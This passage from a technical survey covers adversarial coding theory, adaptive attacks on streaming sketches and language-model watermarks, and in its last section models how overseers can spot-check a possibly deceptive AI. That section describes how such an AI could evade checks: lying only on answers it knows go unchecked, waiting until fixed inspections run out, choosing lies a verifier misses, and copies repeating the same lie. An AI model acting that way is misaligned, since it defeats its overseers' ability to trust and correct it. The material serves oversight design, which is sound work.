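In June 2026, Lu and colleagues gave a heuristic construction that avoids list decoding. They first construct a secret-key code that reaches rate 1 - H(p). They then publish, as the seed, obfuscated encoding and decoding programs that contain the key. If the obfuscation is ideal, meaning that people can run the programs but learn nothing else from them, the result is a seeded code at rate 1 - H(p) for every p below 1/4. No real obfuscation method can meet this ideal for all programs, so the argument supports the code's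 security without proving it. The seed is also no longer a plain random string, and whoever generates it must be trusted to delete the secret key.

### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced two results that might seem to threaten these codes. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0, where n is the number of variables.

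None of the codes in this section assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One can write the search for a hash collision as a 3-SAT formula, but the new algorithm is far too slow to break a function that is secure against polynomial-time attacks. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

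2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing algorithms for NP problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT introduces too many variables. Translating a hash function has a similar effect, since the formula usually needs variables for the intermediate steps of the computation as well as for the input.

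The algorithm does not help practical attacks either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every formula that fits into a computer's memory. The dark-matter assumption is the only one in the table that requires exponential security, but it too concerns polynomial-time attackers, so the refutation does not contradict it.

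A proof that P equals NP would mean that one-way functions do not exist and, by the converse, that no efficient randomized or seeded code beats the Singleton bound. In December, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that readers should not expect AI to settle the P versus NP question soon. This is one expert's judgment, and a month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow had admitted to giving up on predicting what AI would prove next.

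The other result bears more directly on particular assumptions. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

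The statement names no algorithm, so we cannot tell from it whether DDH, QR or DCR is affected. There is reason for caution because DDH fails if discrete logarithms are easy to compute, and QR and DCR fail if large numbers are easy to factor. Much of the public-key cryptography that the new standards are meant to replace depends on the same two problems. A large quantum computer would solve both, regardless of what the companies have found.

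The reported weaknesses do not seem to include a practical attack on LWE in general, because such an attack would also break ML-KEM, one of the NIST standards, which relies on a structured variant of LWE. Anthropic also describes the weaknesses as unrelated to its recent papers on lattice cryptography, the field to which LWE belongs, but this does not settle what those papers imply for LWE. The 2025 binary codes of Lu and colleagues remain secure as long as LWE holds, even if the other three assumptions fail.

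The large-alphabet codes are the least exposed to a broken hardness assumption, because they can use any one-way function or any collision-resistant hash. As Silbak and Wichs note, nearly every concrete hardness assumption in cryptography yields a collision-resistant hash. If factoring turned out to be easy, users could switch to a hash function based on another problem.

Breaking a computational assumption later also does less harm to a code than to encryption. An attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it once the cipher is broken, but cannot corrupt a transmission that the receiver has already decoded. Data in long-term storage lacks this protection, since an attacker who gains access to the disk years from now can use whatever methods exist by then.

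## Repeated use and the leaking of hidden randomness

A code with a public seed hides nothing from the adversary, so attacking it many times reveals nothing new. But if a code relies on hidden random bits and reuses them while an adversary watches the results, each result can reveal something about those bits. A shared secret, for example, is safe for only one transmission.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

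The usual terms come from the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next one arrives. *On the power of randomization in online algorithms* (Ben-David, Karp and colleagues, 1990) distinguished adversaries by what they see of the algorithm's random choices. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must fix the whole sequence of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers.

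Suppose a computer keeps 100 of 101 pages in fast memory. When a program requests the missing page, the computer must fetch it and drop another. An adaptive adversary sees which page the computer dropped and requests that one next, so every request is a miss, even if the computer chooses at random. The best plan made with all the requests known beforehand would miss at most once per 100 requests. Against an oblivious adversary, a good random rule causes only about five times as many misses as that plan.

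Ben-David and colleagues showed that this loss is general. When an adaptive adversary chooses the requests and the algorithm's cost is compared with the optimal cost of serving them in hindsight, a randomized algorithm can do no better than the best deterministic one.

### A checker with a fixed secret set

Suppose a checker secretly picks 10 of 1,000 items and inspects the same 10 in every round. An adversary decides which items to make bad, and after each round the checker reports whether any inspected item was bad. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10, and 77 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁷⁷ of them, or about 1.5 × 10²³, so the adversary needs at least 78 answers to be sure of identifying the set.

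Adaptive group testing, a method for finding a few special items by testing whole groups, comes close to this minimum. The adversary makes 64 items bad at once. If the checker reports nothing, none of the 64 is in its set, which can happen at most 15 times because only 990 items are outside the set. If the checker reports a bad item, the adversary halves the group six times to find one inspected item. Finding all 10 this way takes at most 70 rounds, so the whole search takes at most 85, including the rounds with no report. After that, the adversary can make 990 items bad in every round without being caught.

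This search sets off many alarms, but an adversary can exploit a fixed set without completing the search. If it makes 100 random items bad, the checker has a 35 percent chance of inspecting none of them. When that happens, the adversary knows it can safely make the same 100 items bad in every later round.

If the checker draws a new set every round, the adversary can learn nothing about the next draw from past answers. An adversary that makes 100 items bad in each of ten rounds then has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of escaping notice. The checker still inspects 10 items per round, so the only extra work is drawing random numbers that the adversary cannot predict.

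### Attacks on sketches

Drawing new random bits is harder when an algorithm has used the old ones to compress data that it no longer has. A streaming algorithm reads a long series of updates, such as network traffic, and keeps a running estimate in far less memory than the data would need. Let x be the vector that records how often each of n items has occurred. The AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy, estimates the sum of the squares of these counts. It draws a random sign sᵢ, either 1 or -1, for each item and stores the single number

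Z = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + ... + sₙxₙ

Squaring Z gives the desired sum plus terms of the form sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ, which average to zero if the signs are independent of the data. To reduce the error, the algorithm averages the squares of many such counters.

An adversary that sees only the estimates can destroy this independence. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe an attack that adds an item only if doing so raises the estimate enough. With a single counter, the adversary inserts items one at a time and deletes any that don't raise the estimate. Every item it keeps has the same sign as the first. After 1,000 attempts, about 500 items remain, so the correct answer is about 500, but the estimate is about 500², or 250,000.

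Averaging more counters only delays the failure. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the sketch has t counters, an adversary can make the estimate wrong by more than half with a number of updates proportional to t, even without deletions.

Random sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose an algorithm keeps a random sample of a stream of numbers, and the adversary sees which ones it keeps. The adversary sends a larger number after each one that enters the sample and a smaller number after each one that does not. By always choosing the midpoint of the remaining range, the adversary makes every new number larger than all the sampled ones and smaller than all the others. The sample ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is useless as an estimate of the stream's median. This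 attack needs numbers with about as many binary digits as the stream has items. In less extreme cases, a somewhat larger sample protects against the adversary, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues describe sampling as quite robust.

The AMS sketch is an example of a linear sketch, which stores Ax for a random matrix A with r rows, where r is usually much smaller than n. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, found an attack that works on all linear sketches that estimate the length of x. The adversary needs only a yes-or-no answer to each query, namely whether the vector is long or short. Its goal is to learn the row space, which consists of the directions that the sketch measures. A vector perpendicular to all of them gives Ax = 0, so the sketch cannot distinguish it from zero, however long it is. The attack has three steps:

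1. Query random vectors of a suitable average length and keep those that the algorithm calls long. The algorithm sees only the part of each vector that lies in the row space, so it is more likely to answer "long" when that part happens to be large. The vectors that the adversary keeps therefore lean slightly towards the row space.
2. Combine many of these vectors by computing the direction in which they are jointly longest. This direction lies almost entirely in the row space.
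3. Repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to the directions already found, until only a few are missing.

The attack takes at most r rounds, and the number of queries is polynomial in r. It works unless r is nearly n, in which case the sketch saves almost no memory. The adversary needs only polynomial time, so cryptography cannot protect a linear sketch. The algorithm also can't switch to a new matrix A′, because it would have to compute A′x without having stored x.

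### Limiting what the answers reveal

A streaming algorithm could give each of m answers from a separate, independent copy of itself, but this takes m times as much memory. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that far fewer copies are enough if the correct answer rarely changes by much. They define the flip number λ as the largest number of times the answer can change by a factor of 1 + ε during the stream. For example, if a stream only adds items, the number of distinct items can only grow, and growing from one to a million takes about 145 increases of 10 percent.

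Their first method, sketch switching, keeps publishing the same estimate until the active copy's estimate differs noticeably from it. The algorithm then publishes the new estimate, retires that copy and activates the next. Between changes, the adversary sees a constant output, so one can work out in advance which updates it would send if the output stayed constant. The active copy therefore processes a fixed stream until it is retired, and its ordinary guarantee applies. The method needs about λ copies.

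The second method uses a single copy with an extremely small failure probability. With a million updates, at most 145 changes to the published answer and a million possible values, there are fewer than 2^5,000 possible sequences of published answers. A given deterministic adversary sends one particular stream in response to each sequence. If the copy's failure probability on any fixed stream is far below 2^(-5,000), it will probably work on all these streams, much as Ahlswede's reduced set of codes works for all state sequences. Memory often grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so this method can be practical.

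Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, reduced the number of copies to about √λ, apart from logarithmic factors. Differential privacy normally protects people whose records are in a database. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases S and S′ that differ in one record and any set T of outputs,

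Pr[M(S) is in T] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(S′) is in T] + δ

Here ε measures the privacy loss, not the accuracy of the estimate. Hassidim and colleagues treat the random bits of each copy as one record, so the published answers reveal little about any one copy's bits. Every copy processes the whole stream. The algorithm keeps its old estimate while a noisy count suggests that most copies still agree with it. Otherwise it publishes an approximate median of their estimates, also computed with random noise.

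On a fixed stream, each copy is accurate with probability at least 90 percent. If the total privacy loss is 0.01, a general theorem guarantees that about 80 percent of the copies will almost certainly be accurate even on a stream chosen in response to the answers, and the median will then be accurate too. The privacy loss over λ published changes grows roughly with √λ, so the number of copies does too. If λ is a million, the method needs on the order of a thousand copies times logarithmic factors. For λ = 145, those factors may cancel the saving.

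Ben-Eliezer and colleagues report that for some problems extra memory of this kind is unavoidable. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) also gives a square-root relation, for CountSketch, a linear sketch that finds the most frequent items. An adversary can break the standard version with about as many queries as the size of the sketch, whereas a modified version withstands roughly the square of that number.

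If the adversary has limited computing power, an algorithm can be protected with almost no extra memory. For counting distinct items, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use a pseudorandom function with a secret key to disguise each item before the algorithm processes it. The adversary then cannot choose items that have a particular effect on the algorithm.

### Adding new random bits during the stream

When a stream includes deletions, the correct answer can rise and fall repeatedly, so λ can be as large as the length of the stream. Because the attack on linear sketches also works in this setting, researchers conjectured that every robust algorithm for estimating frequency moments, such as the sum of squares, would need memory proportional to n. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues disproved this conjecture in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026). They point out that a linear sketch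 draws all its random bits at the start, so the adversary has the rest of the stream to work them out. Their algorithm starts new sketches with new random bits along the way.

Let z be the vector of counts when a new sketch starts, and q the change since then. The new sketch has seen only q, and an older one has seen z. The algorithm has to estimate

‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩ + ‖q‖²

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of z's entries, and ⟨z, q⟩ measures how far z and q point in the same direction. If q is unrelated to z, the middle term is small, and the algorithm can add the estimates from the two sketches. If the middle term is large, q itself contains information about z, and the algorithm uses it to improve its later estimates. The older sketch serves mainly to detect wrong estimates. Since each error teaches the algorithm something about z, it rarely has to publish an answer that reveals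 the older sketch's random bits.

For the sum of squares, the memory is polynomial in log n and 1/ε, where ε is again the permitted relative error. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) extended this to all frequency moments of order 0 to 2, including the number of distinct items.

These algorithms protect random bits that the adversary can learn about only from published answers. If the adversary can also read the algorithm's memory, Woodruff and Zhou report that estimating the length of x is impossible in general with much less than n memory. Cryptography helps with some other tasks, such as recovering a vector with few nonzero entries, if the adversary's computing power is limited. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) instead limits the adversary to keeping k bits between updates,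 and the algorithm's memory grows in proportion to 2^k, a factor of about a thousand for k = 10.

### When seeing the data hardly helps

Statisticians call an adversary adaptive if it sees the data before corrupting them, even if it acts only once. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an algorithm can remove nearly all of the advantage this gives the adversary by collecting more data and using a random subset of it. In contrast, a channel gains a large advantage from reading the codeword before corrupting it.

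Suppose an algorithm estimates some property of a distribution D from n independent data points. In one standard model, an adaptive adversary sees the points and may replace a fraction η of them. The oblivious adversary must instead replace D in advance with a distribution D′ that differs from it by at most η in total variation, and the algorithm receives points from D′. Blanc and Valiant's method collects m points, lets the adaptive adversary corrupt them, and runs the original algorithm on n of them, chosen at random. A sufficient number of points is of order

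m = n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴

Here d is the number of values the adversary can turn a point into, including the original. For any test of the algorithm's output, the highest probability of passing that the adaptive adversary can achieve is then within ε of the highest that the oblivious adversary can achieve against the original algorithm.

A coin example shows the main difficulty in the proof. Suppose the points are fair coin flips and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the results, it can change all the minority outcomes to the majority outcome. Any two sampled points are then both heads or both tails, with equal probability. Independent draws from a single distribution D′ cannot produce this pattern. But an oblivious adversary could produce it by first tossing a coin to choose between a distribution that gives only heads and one that gives only tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that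 sampling always reduces an adaptive corruption to approximately such a random choice between oblivious ones. At least one of these does as much harm as their average, so the adaptive adversary gains almost nothing.

The guarantee can require a very large sample. For n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ points before an unspecified constant factor. That is only an upper bound, but Blanc and Valiant also prove that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. Their example is estimating the size of a set from random draws when the adversary may remove a fraction of them. For sets of up to N elements, about √N draws are enough against an oblivious adversary, but an adaptive one forces the algorithm to use about N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If N is a million, the algorithm needs about a thousand draws in the first case and a million in the second. With a small sample,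 the algorithm infers the set's size from repeated elements, which an adaptive adversary can see and remove.

This equivalence doesn't contradict the gap between oblivious and omniscient channels, partly because polynomial overhead matters more in coding than in statistics. A polynomial increase in the number of data points may be acceptable in statistics, but if a message of k bits needed k⁴ transmitted bits, the code's rate would tend to zero as k grows.

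The oblivious adversary also lacks different information in the two fields. In Blanc and Valiant's model, it knows D but not the sample. In coding terms, D corresponds to a codeword, and each data point is a random position in it together with the bit there. Even the oblivious adversary then knows the whole codeword, but not which positions the receiver will read. The theorem therefore compares two adversaries that both know the codeword, whereas capacity is higher against an oblivious channel because the codeword is hidden from it.

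### Pseudorandom codes

Watermarks for AI-generated text and images need a code whose secret key stays the same over many uses. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes for this purpose. The codewords look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recognize them even after errors. An unrelated string almost never passes as a codeword.

*New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2025) explains how such a code can watermark a language model. Suppose the model writes its text in bits and, without a watermark, would output 1 as the next bit with probability p, where p is at most 1/2. If the next bit of the codeword is 0, the watermarked model outputs 0. If the codeword bit is 1, it outputs 1 with probability 2p. Since the codeword looks random, the output is still 1 with probability p.

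The output bit matches the codeword bit with probability 1/2 + p. This is 0.8 for p = 0.3 but only 0.51 for p = 0.01, so very predictable text carries little of the watermark. The model acts as a noisy channel for the codeword, and later edits to the text add more errors.

The first proofs covered only edits made without knowledge of the key or of earlier codewords. But someone trying to remove a watermark can first request many watermarked texts from the model. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code withstands such an adversary. The receiver can detect the watermark at any error fraction below 1/2 and read a one-bit message at any error fraction below 1/4. This holds even if the adversary has the encoding key and can produce codewords itself.

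In this code, the secret detection key is a list of parity checks. Each check is a set of about log n positions, and every codeword has an even number of ones in those positions until the encoder adds a little random noise. A random string passes about half the checks. If each check covers 10 positions and a random tenth of the bits are wrong in total, a codeword passes about 55 percent of them. With enough checks, the detector can reliably distinguish codewords from random strings.

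An adversary who knew the checks could defeat the detector by changing a tiny fraction of the bits. But the encoding key and the codewords reveal only which strings the encoder starts from before adding noise. More than polynomially many checks fit all these strings, and the detector's secret checks are a random selection from them. One can therefore analyze the detector as if it drew its checks after the adversary chose the errors. Alrabiah and colleagues show that every error pattern within the budget leaves noticeably more than half of all the possible checks satisfied, so a random selection almost certainly detects the watermark.

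Seeing more codewords does not help an adversary break this protection, but an adversary that can also query the detector may learn about the checks from its answers. To prevent this, Alrabiah and colleagues construct a secret-key code whose decoder recovers both the original message and the random bits used to encode it. The decoder then recomputes the codeword and accepts the received string only if it is within the permitted distance of that codeword. The adversary could have predicted the answer by comparing the string with the codewords it has already seen, so it learns nothing about the key. This code works for error fractions below 1/4.

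These guarantees depend on the difficulty of learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem similar to LWE but with equations between bits. Alrabiah and colleagues have to assume that LPN resists attacks running in time 2^(O(√n)). They note that all known pseudorandom codes have distinguishing attacks that take only slightly more than polynomial time.

Ghentiyala and Guruswami showed that codes that tolerate a constant fraction of errors can be built from weaker assumptions about related problems. They also constructed secret-key codes and proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that the codewords look random to polynomial-time adversaries with somewhat less than n^1.5 bits of memory. They consider these codes unlikely to be practical for watermarking, because most generative models use more memory than that.

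## What the models imply for checking a deceptive AI

Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer thousands of technical questions and suspects the model sometimes lies. The overseer, meaning the people responsible and the tools they trust, has time to check only a few answers. Like the receiver of a corrupted codeword, the overseer wants to recover the truth from something an adversary may have altered. Coding theory applies only to the extent that the two problems match.

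### The analogy and its premises

The AI corresponds to the channel, and its false or misleading answers are the errors. The overseer's choice of what to check, and how, provides the randomness, and independent evidence on the same question provides the redundancy.

Treating lies as errors works for separate factual claims, such as whether a program passed its tests. It works less well when statements are individually true but misleading together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the papers mislead exactly when it is. Someone who treated the papers as independent would put the chance that all ten mislead at one in ten billion, when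 it is one in ten. Checking each paper separately would not reveal this mistake, because it is in how the reader combines them.

The overseer's random choices work like the secret key in sieving, which determines the test that a message must pass. The overseer has an advantage because it both draws and uses the key, so it never has to share it. Scrambling hides which message bit a transmitted bit belongs to. It has no good counterpart here, because an AI has to understand a question to answer it and can often guess what the answer is for.

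Redundancy is the weakest of the three premises. Nobody has designed it for the overseer, who must rely on whatever other evidence exists, such as log files, a repeated experiment or another model's opinion, and for some questions there is no other evidence.

### What the AI knows about the checks

An overseer should assume that the AI knows the checking policy, just as coding theorists assume that the adversary knows the code. The policy must therefore include randomness that the AI can't predict. If the overseer checks every fiftieth answer, an AI that knows this can safely falsify the others.

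The AI must not know whether the overseer will check the answer it is about to give. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes how ticket inspections on Munich's public transport fell short of this, because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. Avenhaus gives this as one reason the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost.

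The safest method is to randomly draw which answers to check only after the AI has given them, so that it cannot observe the draw before answering. The draw can even be public, as in Smith's example of the two iris scans, because the AI has already made any errors. The overseer only has to prevent the AI from changing its answers afterwards. However, a late draw does not help if the overseer can check only certain kinds of questions and the AI can recognize them.

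The table shows what this means for an overseer who checks each answer with probability 2 percent, independently of the others, and always recognizes a lie when checking.

| What the AI knows when it answers | Closest adversary model | Chance of catching at least one of 100 lies | Chance of catching a single lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, but not the hidden draw | Sees the codeword but not the secret key | 87% | 2% |
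| Which answers the overseer will check | Knows the codeword and the key | 0 | 0 |
| The policy, before any draw takes place | Commits to its errors before the key exists | 87% | 2% |

Suppose an AI tells 100 lies, and an overseer checks each answer with an independent probability of 2 percent and recognizes every lie it checks. The overseer catches at least one lie with probability 87 percent, since all 100 escape with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.133. If the AI keeps lying until it is caught, the first lie caught is on average the 50th. If the AI can see which answers the overseer will check, it lies only in the others, and the overseer catches none of the lies even though it checks just as many answers.

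### When checks deter lying

An overseer who is unlikely to catch any given lie may still deter lying. Inspection games, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, model an inspector with limited resources and a second party that may gain by breaking the rules.

Let g be what the AI gains from a lie that escapes, F the penalty if the overseer catches it, and q the probability of a check. An honest answer brings neither gain nor penalty. On average a lie brings

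(1 - q)g - qF

which is negative exactly when

q > g/(g + F)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for states that might violate an arms treaty. A 2 percent chance of being checked deters a lie only if the penalty is more than 49 times the gain.

Deterrence works better when the other side knows the policy. Suppose a bus ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and each inspection costs the bus company 1 euro. Passengers have a reason to pay if the company inspects more than 5 percent of them. But if everyone paid, inspections would bring in no fines, and a company free to change its mind would stop them. So in the equilibrium of Avenhaus's model, about 1.7 percent of passengers travel without a ticket. If the company publicly commits to inspecting slightly more than 5 percent, passengers who care only about money will all pay. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*,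 call this inspector leadership.

If the number of checks is fixed, an AI that counts them can tell when they have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a longer series of periods while the other side counts them. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain and breaks the rules once none are left. An overseer who draws every check independently avoids this, because the AI can never know that no more checks are coming.

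The condition applies even to an AI that does not calculate its chances. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models people who copy whatever seems to work for others, so violations spread when their average payoff is higher than that of compliance. Training has a similar effect on an AI model, since it reinforces behaviour that earned more reward. If the overseer checks too rarely during training, the AI can learn to lie.

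False alarms make deterrence harder because they also penalize honest answers. Suppose an undetected lie gains the AI 1 unit and a detected lie loses it 9. The overseer must then catch at least 10 percent of lies to deter lying. If 5 percent of honest answers trigger a false alarm that loses the AI 8 units, the minimum rises to 14 percent under Avenhaus's condition.

Deterrence fails when a single lie gains enough, because an overseer can shut down or retrain a model but can't increase the penalty indefinitely. If the largest possible penalty is 100 units, deterring a lie that gains 1 unit requires checking about 1 percent of the time, a lie that gains 100 requires 50 percent, and a lie that gains 10,000 requires 99 percent. In von Stengel's model, the inspector can use the same schedule whatever the other side stands to gain, but only because the penalty grows in proportion to the gain.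 The threat of shutdown or retraining is also unlikely to deter an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon.

### Many small lies and one decisive lie

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates these cases in the essay *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Overseers can then tolerate failures long enough to find them and train them away.

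The formal version compares the model with an ideally aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take new data into account. The aim is to keep the total loss below a constant times

ρk√T

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound on this average is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. The bound is useless if a single decision can cause as much loss as all the others combined.

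Standard proofs of such bounds cover only the simpler case of a convex loss function, but Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly. The argument also assumes that the overseer can score decisions correctly. Otherwise, even a low-stakes world can go badly wrong through a long series of small changes that nobody understands.

Checking 2 percent of the AI's outputs suits the low-stakes case. The overseer misses about 49 lies before catching the first, which is tolerable if each does little harm and retraining then stops the rest. But the same check misses a decisive lie 98 percent of the time, and catching it after the damage is done doesn't help.

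Overseers can respond by checking important answers more often. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should concentrate on the areas where violations are most profitable, and that violations concentrate there too. If 10 of 10,000 answers could be decisive, an overseer can check all 10 before anyone acts on them, and 2 percent of the rest. This takes about 210 checks instead of 200, but the overseer must be able to recognize those 10.

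*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that for some tasks it is unsafe to try something and observe the result. Checking whether an AI would seize an opportunity to cause serious harm is one such task, since the most direct test is to give it the opportunity.

### No limit on the number of lies

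A deceptive AI can falsify any number of its answers, so the results on error correction, which assume a limit on errors, do not carry over directly.

Error detection tolerates more corruption than error correction does. The large-alphabet code with a hash detects changes in 99 of 100 symbols, and even plain repetition reveals a change unless the adversary alters every copy in the same way. If the overseer has one reliable source that the AI cannot influence, a contradiction between sources shows that something is wrong, though not necessarily which source to believe.

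An overseer can also measure the share of lies instead of assuming a limit. Suppose the AI gives 5,000 answers, and the overseer then checks 100 of them at random and finds no lies. If more than 3 percent of the answers were lies, a sample of 100 would contain none less than 5 percent of the time. The overseer can therefore be fairly confident that the AI told at most about 150 lies, provided the checks catch every lie in the sample.

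This limit applies only to those 5,000 answers, since the AI may behave differently later. Lies within the limit can also do considerable harm. If each conclusion depends on the majority of three answers, two lies can overturn it, so 150 well-placed lies can overturn 75 conclusions.

### Checks that miss lies

In sieving, a wrong message passes the test with a tiny probability that the parties can calculate. Checks on an AI are much less reliable. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often one AI model accepted wrong solutions that models of different sizes gave to school mathematics problems. The checking model missed 12 percent of the smallest model's errors and 55 percent of those made by a model 28 times as large. They attribute the difference to the larger model's errors being subtler.

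If the checker misses 55 percent of lies, the 2 percent check has a 0.9 percent chance of catching any given lie. Its chance of catching at least one of 100 lies is 60 percent, compared with 87 percent if the checker missed none. A stronger checker can miss fewer lies but reject more correct answers. Rajput and colleagues found that, on harder problems, one such checker missed only about 5 percent of errors but rejected 46 percent of all answers, although only 39 percent were wrong.

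Misses also weaken deterrence. If a check recognizes a lie with probability λ, the condition becomes

q > g/(λ(g + F))

as Kolokoltsov and colleagues show. If (1 - λ)g is greater than λF, lying pays even when the overseer checks everything. For λ = 0.45, this happens once the gain exceeds about 82 percent of the penalty.

These calculations assume that misses are random, but an AI that knows a checker's weaknesses can choose lies that the checker always misses. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the violator picks the method that is hardest to detect, and the inspector picks the test that performs best in its worst case.

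In an AMD code, any given change passes the check for only a few values of the random element r. This suggests that an overseer could defend against a deceptive AI by choosing the method of checking at random. Suppose there are ten kinds of lies and ten methods, each method misses three kinds, and each kind escapes three methods. If the overseer always uses the same method, the AI can stick to the three kinds that method misses. If the overseer picks a method at random after the AI has answered, the check has a 70 percent chance of catching any given kind of lie. This defence fails for lies that all ten methods miss, whereas the algebra of AMD codes rules out changes that pass for every value of r.

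### Evidence that fails together

Repeating a check does not reduce errors if the checkers always fail together. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, and different models share much of their training data, so asking several of them may add little evidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes are worth about

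k/(1 + (k - 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. No number of such judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines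 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

A model is particularly poor at checking itself. In tests with questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

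Conventional software can fail in the same way. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that counted objects in a satellite catalogue, using different programming languages and data structures. They agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong because both programs used the same mistaken definitions.

All these studies concern honest errors. Copies of a deceptive model could cause worse errors, since they might all tell the same lie without communicating. If three of an overseer's five sources are copies of one model, that model controls three fifths of the symbols. No code allows unique decoding against an adversary that controls half the symbols, unless the sender has a secret.

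List decoding still helps if the truth is among the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so the list of different answers was probably short. One reliable piece of outside evidence, such as the text of the law, could then identify the correct answer, as the secret tag does in sieving.

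### An overseer with less computing power

The AI may be able to compute far more than the people who check it. This rules out the keyless codes of Guruswami and Smith and those of Shaltiel and Silbak for channels of size n^c, because they require a receiver that can compute more than the channel.

Hidden random checks do not depend on such an advantage. The 87 percent probability in the earlier example, like the guarantees for sieving with a secret key and for AMD codes, holds against an AI with unlimited computing power. But the overseer must choose the checks using a source the AI cannot predict, such as physical noise, and must be able to recognize a lie when checking.

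Codes with a public seed also work, as long as the AI cannot break the hash function. An overseer can use the same function to detect whether the AI changes its answers. Before drawing the checks, the overseer stores a hash of the answers where the AI cannot alter it. If the AI later presents a different answer, the hash will not match. But a matching hash does not show that the original answer was true, and no cryptographic assumption makes a false answer hard to write.

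### Errors without deceptive intent

In the discussion so far, the AI has chosen its lies deliberately. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that training can produce errors that reviewers miss even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe.

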